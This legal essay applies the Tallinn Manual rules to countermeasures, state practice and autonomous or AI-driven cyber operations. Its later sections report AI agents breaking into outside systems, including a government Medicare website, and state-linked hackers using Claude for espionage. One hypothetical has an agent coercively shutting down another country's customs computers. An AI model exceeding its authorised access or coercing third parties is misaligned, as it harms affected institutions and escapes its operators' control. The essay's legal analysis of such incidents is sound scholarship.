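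Private companies have no right under international law to take countermeasures. When North Korea hacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the United States could have taken them or authorised Sony to act on its behalf, but Sony had no right of its own to hack back.

The *Texas Law Review* essay argues that these rules are unworkable for cyber operations. It says countermeasures were unavailable after the theft of the Democratic Party emails, even if the theft was an unlawful intervention. Its reason is that by the time the United States was confident about who was responsible, a countermeasure would have looked like punishment. The delay was a real problem, but the argument goes too far. The leaks continued until 6 November, a month after the formal accusation, so there was arguably still something to stop. A state may also take countermeasures to obtain reparation for a breach that is over. The sanctions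 and expulsions that President Obama announced on 29 December were retorsion, which did not require him to prove that Russia had broken any rule.

A state may also take countermeasures when another state fails to exercise due diligence. If a state could stop a gang of hackers but refuses to, the victim state may hack the gang, and this counts as a countermeasure against the state that refused. France accepts that such a failure can justify countermeasures but says it can never justify the use of force.

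If the state is willing but unable to stop the gang, it has not breached any obligation. Schmitt writes that the victim must then rely on law enforcement. But in the same article, he uses terrorists operating from "powerless" states to illustrate the plea of necessity. The two passages are consistent only if necessity is reserved for the worst cases, as its conditions suggest. An attack on blood banks during a natural disaster would arguably qualify, but one on the system for booking routine medical appointments would not. Whether the government has already labelled the system "critical infrastructure" makes no difference.

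### May other states help?

Rule 24 allows only the injured state to take countermeasures. This is a problem for small countries, which may be unable to put pressure on a large one. In 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, argued that states that are not directly injured may take countermeasures to support one that is. France rejected collective countermeasures in its position paper the same year.

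Kaljulaid's proposal would make countermeasures useful to the states that most need them. But each additional state that took part would be committing an otherwise unlawful act based on an attribution that may be wrong and that another state may have made. Allies can avoid this problem by joining in retorsion, which needs no legal justification.

### Do governments use the rules?

The best-known test of whether states follow the manuals is *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, published in 2018 by two Israeli lawyers, Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany. It examines what the governments involved in eleven cases after the first manual appeared did and said, looking for evidence of practice and *opinio juris*. One case concerned attacks on American banks and a dam in New York State. The United States charged seven Iranians in 2016, and its officials spoke of crimes and sabotage.

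Efrony and Shany found that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn rules, and that states showed uneven interest in making the law more certain. They also found that a growing need to coordinate responses to cyberattacks might lead states to view the rules more favourably.

The study covers an early period. The second manual, which contains most of the peacetime rules, came out in February 2017, so governments could not have used it in the earlier cases. Public statements are also an incomplete guide, because a government may consult the manual in private and decide not to make a legal argument.

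Mačák (2019), in *On the Shelf, but Close at Hand*, accepts that states had said little and explains this by what he calls the "glass house" dilemma. The states best able to attack others online also depend most on computers, so they want loose rules for their own attacks but strict ones for attacks against them. He gives the example of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which in October 2018 accused the GRU of a series of operations "in flagrant violation of international law", including stealing emails from a television station and trying to break into Foreign Office systems. It did not say which obligations Russia had breached. Sovereignty was the obvious rule to cite, at least for the attempted Foreign Office break-in, but the Attorney General had denied five months earlier that any such rule existed.

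Mačák also thinks the manuals can influence the law even when governments disagree with them, because a public rejection helps to show what a state believes the law to be. He cites the 1994 manual on war at sea. Several military manuals drew on it, and the United States later told the International Court of Justice that it mostly reflected customary law. Boer, replying to the same study, was more doubtful about asking whether states use the rules, which she thought made sense only "at first sight".

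Since then governments have engaged with the manual much more openly, mainly in the national positions that began to multiply in 2019. Ireland's account of due diligence closely follows Rule 7 and cites it. Norway, Romania and Sweden use the manual's phrase "serious adverse consequences". France refers to the manual's experts by name and rejects the majority's view that a victim state may use force against hackers in a state unwilling or unable to stop them.

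Governments have been slower to invoke international law when they accuse each other. In April 2025 the French foreign ministry blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, for attacks on about ten French organisations since 2021. It said the attacks were contrary to the UN's voluntary norms of responsible behaviour, but named no legal rule that Russia had broken. It could have named sovereignty, which the attacks violated under France's own broad view of that rule.

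## What do the rules mean for autonomous cyber operations?

Tallinn Manual 2.0 contains very little about software that acts without a person directing it. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) notes that the manual mentions autonomous operation when it defines "software agents" and "worms", but does not examine the legal implications. Diplomats have mostly avoided the subject too, concentrating on physical machines in UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons expressly excludes cyber systems.

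After the manual came out, the CCDCOE published a study of the subject by Rain Liivoja, Maarja Naagel and Ann Väljataga in 2019, and then the 2021 book. The book has thirteen chapters by different authors on topics such as attribution, targeting and war crimes. Neither work went through the manual's process of adopting rules by consensus, but Schmitt and Jensen each wrote a chapter of the book, and their chapters show how two of the manual's experts would extend its rules.

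### What counts as autonomous?

The 2019 study defines autonomous operation as performing a task "without requiring real-time interaction with a human operator". An autonomous cyber capability is software that carries out some significant function in this way. This broad definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it covers many firewalls as well as Stuxnet, which carried all its instructions with it.

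Autonomy comes in degrees. Lawyers often describe a person as "in the loop" if they help run a system, "on the loop" if they watch it and can step in, and "out of the loop" if they do neither. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja 2024), a paper for the Australian Army's research centre, adds that a system may be autonomous in some functions and not in others. On this view, autonomy is a form of human control that people exercise in advance by setting the software's goals and limits.

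AI makes that advance control less precise. Stuxnet's makers knew exactly which equipment they were targeting and could test the worm against it. An AI agent may receive only a goal and some boundaries, and may then choose steps its developers did not expect.

### Software as a tool

In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, which became a chapter of the 2021 book, Schmitt (2020) first argues that software is not an independent actor in law, because people program it and decide to use it. If a military unit uses an autonomous capability, the operation is attributable to the unit's state, even if the unit could not have foreseen the results. Autonomy may make it harder to find out who launched an operation, but it does not change the legal test for attribution.

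Whether the state has also breached an obligation can depend on what it intended. Some rules, such as the prohibition of genocide, require intent. The manual's experts agreed in their commentary to Rule 4 that an operation violates sovereignty if it has the necessary effects, even if the state did not intend them.

Schmitt gives the example of a state that sends an autonomous program to map a computer system in another country. The state wants only information, and espionage is not generally unlawful in itself, but the program unexpectedly damages the system. The operation is attributable to the state, so whether it violated sovereignty depends on how bad the damage is. The experts would agree that it did if the owner has to replace hardware, but they would be divided if the owner only has to reinstall software. If the damage is serious enough, the state owes reparation even though nobody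 in its government wanted or expected the damage.

Schmitt points out that excusing the mistake, though it may seem less harsh on the spying state, would leave the victim to bear the loss, because a state owes reparation only for a wrongful act. He adds that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more logical it is for that state to bear the risk.

Intervention is different because coercion implies a purpose. In another of Schmitt's examples, a state uses autonomous software to steal vaccine research during a pandemic, and the laboratories have to shut down temporarily to check their data. The state wants the research and is not trying to force a change in health policy, so the theft is not prohibited intervention, even though it delays the vaccine. The theft could still violate sovereignty if the laboratories are working with the government, because Schmitt regards dealing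 with a pandemic as an inherently governmental function.

Haataja extends the argument to the use of force, which generally requires no intent either. Stuxnet spread to computers in other countries but did no damage there. If it had accidentally wrecked centrifuges in a third country, its makers would have used force against that country as well as Iran. But the accident would not have counted as intervention in the third country's affairs, because they did not want to change its policies.

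The dispute over whether sovereignty is a rule therefore matters more for autonomous software than for ordinary hacking. Britain holds that it is not a rule. On that view, the damage in the mapping example would break one of these rules only if it amounted to a use of force, because nobody meant to coerce anyone.

### Harm that nobody could foresee

Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, agrees that responsibility should not depend on intent, but would limit it to consequences that were reasonably foreseeable when the state deployed the software. A state that releases an AI tool without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision would be responsible for the harm that predictably follows. The state would also have to anticipate well-known kinds of tampering, such as feeding corrupted data to a model. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented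 manipulation might break the chain of causation.

Schmitt goes further and accepts that a state may breach an obligation through unforeseeable effects. The two approaches would usually lead to the same result, because a state that deploys an AI agent abroad can foresee that the agent might misbehave. They differ if, for instance, a third state takes over the agent by an unknown technique and uses it to attack a hospital. Marques might excuse the state that deployed the agent, but under Schmitt's reasoning that state could still be in breach.

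Schmitt's approach is closer to the commentary on Rule 4, which is based on the consequences of an operation, not on how carefully the state prepared it. His approach is also easier for a victim to use, because the victim can show that its computers stopped working but is unlikely to have access to another country's test records.

### Automatic hack-back

Defensive software that works only inside the network it protects raises no sovereignty problem, because it has no effects abroad. A "hack-back" disrupts the computers behind an attack in another country, and may violate that country's sovereignty unless the defender has a legal justification. If software launches the hack-back automatically, the defender still needs that justification, but nobody checks beforehand whether it applies.

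A state could most obviously justify an automatic hack-back as a countermeasure. Responding automatically leaves no time for the usual notice, but France, the Netherlands, the United States and Britain have all rejected a strict duty to give it. Schmitt concludes that an automatic hack-back without notice could be lawful if the state can argue cogently that it had to act without warning. A state might be able to argue this after an attack on critical infrastructure, but a program that never gives notice would be hard to defend.

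Proportionality is harder to ensure. The software would have to estimate both the injury to the defender and the harm its response would do. If the response causes excessive harm, the defender has broken the law, even if the excess was unforeseeable.

A defender also needs to be fairly certain which state is responsible. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so software that strikes back at the apparent source could hit an uninvolved country. Even finding the right computer does not show that the person using it was acting for a state.

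The conditions for a plea of necessity are very hard to program, although the plea looks more suitable for automation because it does not require a state to be responsible for the peril. Neither "essential interest" nor "grave and imminent peril" has a clear definition, and an attack on critical infrastructure does not always endanger an essential interest.

Self-defence requires the most judgement. Haataja imagines a program called Chaos that protects a government's networks and can act abroad. If Chaos only traces an attack to its source, few states would object. If it disrupts computers abroad, it probably violates sovereignty, and if it causes significant physical damage, that is probably a use of force. To justify force as self-defence, Chaos would have to recognise an armed attack, identify the state responsible, rule out peaceful responses and limit the force it used. Haataja argues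 that some of these judgements are political and strategic, so programmers cannot reduce them to code. Using such a program in anticipation of an attack would be even harder to justify. If Chaos found another state's malware in a power grid, it could usually delete the malware, making force unnecessary.

| Justification | What the software would have to judge | Does a reasonable mistake of fact excuse the state? |
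|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures | Which state is responsible, how much harm is proportionate, and whether there is time for notice | No, according to most of the experts |
| Necessity | Whether an essential interest is in grave and imminent peril, and whether there is any other way to protect it | No, according to the International Law Commission |
| Self-defence | Whether there is an armed attack, who is behind it, and whether force is necessary and proportionate | Yes, according to the experts, but the case law points the other way |

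### Honest mistakes

Most of the experts would not excuse even a reasonable mistake in taking countermeasures, because they wanted to keep countermeasures from spreading and worried about escalation. The others argued that an honest and reasonable mistake should excuse the state, because states must be able to defend themselves even against operations that fall short of an armed attack.

The experts were more lenient about self-defence, concluding that a reasonable mistake about the need for force would excuse its use, because a state that wrongly decides not to respond to an armed attack may suffer terribly. Marko Milanovic has found some state practice that supports this view, but Schmitt acknowledges that the International Court of Justice seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment. The International Law Commission has also written that mistakes are treated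 the same way for countermeasures as for other justifications, which include self-defence. The experts' exception is sensible, but it has less authority behind it than their rule on countermeasures.

It is also unclear how the exception would apply to software. A mistake is reasonable if a person had good grounds for what they believed, but when a program strikes back by itself, there may be nobody who held any belief about the attack. A court could ask whether officials had good reason to trust the program, given its performance in tests, or whether a competent officer with the same information would have made the same mistake. The experts' exception does not determine which standard applies, and a well-tested program might meet the first but not the second, because AI systems sometimes make errors that no person would.

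On any view, a mistake about the law does not excuse a state, even if the mistake was reasonable. This applies when a state's program classifies an operation as an armed attack because its developers set the threshold too low.

### Problems of fact or of law?

Schmitt concludes that autonomy mostly makes it harder to predict what an operation will do, and that such difficulties are "dilemmas of fact, not law". Haataja largely agrees that the core legal issues are not new, but argues that AI increases the risk of violations because it is less predictable, and that automatic hack-back increases the risk further. Haataja recommends rigorous testing, limits on how far a program can spread, and time limits after which it erases itself.

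Haataja is less worried about offensive operations, because states often build the software for one particular operation and know what effects to expect. Events in 2026 make this less reassuring, because AI companies did not foresee what agents they had built themselves would do. Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) lists several cases in which such agents broke into outside systems. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over a German website, while Anthropic reported four incidents involving its Claude models.

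Van Benthem points out that none of these incidents has yet been between states. But she asks what would happen if a state's defensive AI interfered with another state's sovereignty without the knowledge of the officials who deployed it. On Schmitt's reasoning, this would be a violation if the effects were serious enough, even though the officials didn't know.

The rule against intervention is harder to apply. Suppose a government asks an AI agent to help it win a trade dispute, and the agent shuts down the other country's customs computers until that country gives way. No official chose to coerce anyone. Schmitt and Haataja both judge intervention by the state's intention, so this seems not to be a prohibited intervention, even though the victim has suffered what the rule is meant to prevent. A worm with fixed instructions doesn't raise this problem, because it would coerce a state only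 if someone had designed it to.

Schmitt's conclusion therefore seems right for sovereignty and force, where legality depends mainly on effects. It is less convincing for intervention and for mistakes in self-defence, where legality depends on what someone intended or believed. In those areas, autonomy raises the legal question of whose intention or belief counts when the software made the choice.

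### A state-linked group with an AI agent

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations around the world. The company estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

If Schmitt is right that software is a tool, legal attribution depends on the relationship between the hackers and China, not on that percentage. "State-sponsored" is not a legal category. If the hackers were intelligence officers, Rule 15 would make China responsible for everything they did with Claude, including anything the agent did against their wishes. If they were private contractors, Rule 17 would require proof of Chinese instructions, direction or control.

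An unpredictable agent could make it easier for a government to avoid responsibility for private hackers it has instructed. If the hackers' agent attacks a target the government never mentioned, the government can say the hackers exceeded their instructions. This defence would be weaker if the instructions were very broad, because an order to collect whatever looks useful arguably covers any target the agent picks.

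Even if the operation were attributed to China, it would be hard to show that China had breached an obligation. Anthropic described the theft of information, which is not in itself unlawful under international law and does not coerce anyone. The operation would violate sovereignty under the broad views held by France and the African Union, but probably not under the experts' territorial test unless it also caused damage or loss of functionality.

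### A company's agent on a government website

According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a government website for Medicare statistics on 18 June 2026. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent had reached non-public files, but investigators did not believe it had accessed personal information. *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August. It told Australia on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have given notice sooner, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

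Under the manual's rules, the United States does not appear to be responsible for the intrusion. OpenAI is a private company, and Albanese traced the incident to a task set by its research team. Nothing in his account suggests that American officials instructed or controlled the agent, or later adopted its conduct as their own. If software is a tool, the agent's acts are OpenAI's, and they are no more attributable to the United States than a human employee's would be. If an American intelligence agency had been running the same agent for the same purpose, the agent's conduct would be attributable to the United States even if nobody at the agency had wanted it to enter the website.

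Australia might instead argue that the United States failed to exercise due diligence, assuming the agent operated from American territory. The United States doubts that this duty is binding, and the claim would face several difficulties even under Rules 6 and 7. The known consequences were not obviously serious. The experts also limited the duty to ending operations that are still under way, and this one seems to have ended before anyone reported it.

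Another obstacle is showing that the United States knew. OpenAI knew about the breach in August, but that does not mean the government did, and Hashim's timeline does not show when American officials found out. Some governments would also ask whether the United States should have known. That argument is weak for 18 June, because the break-in at Hugging Face did not happen until July, but it would be stronger for later incidents. Hashim reports that researchers at Transluce, an AI safety organisation, found signs of OpenAI agents trying to get into websites as late as 16 September, when the danger was already public.

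Ireland's proposal for a preventive duty would not clearly help either, because it concerns operations that people are planning, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have planned this one. A government that wants due diligence to cover AI agents would need to say that the duty extends to known risks from a company's software, even if nobody intends harm.

Without a breach by the United States, Australia could not take countermeasures against it. Nor could it plead necessity, since unauthorised access to health statistics is hardly a grave and imminent peril. It could still respond with retorsion, block the agent from its networks, and apply its own criminal law. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, set up a taskforce and asked for advice on whether to refer the matter to the police. None of these steps needs special justification under international law. But Australian police could not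 lawfully search OpenAI's servers in the United States remotely without American consent. Schmitt regards that kind of search as usurping a governmental function, so it would violate American sovereignty even though the original intrusion probably did not violate Australia's.
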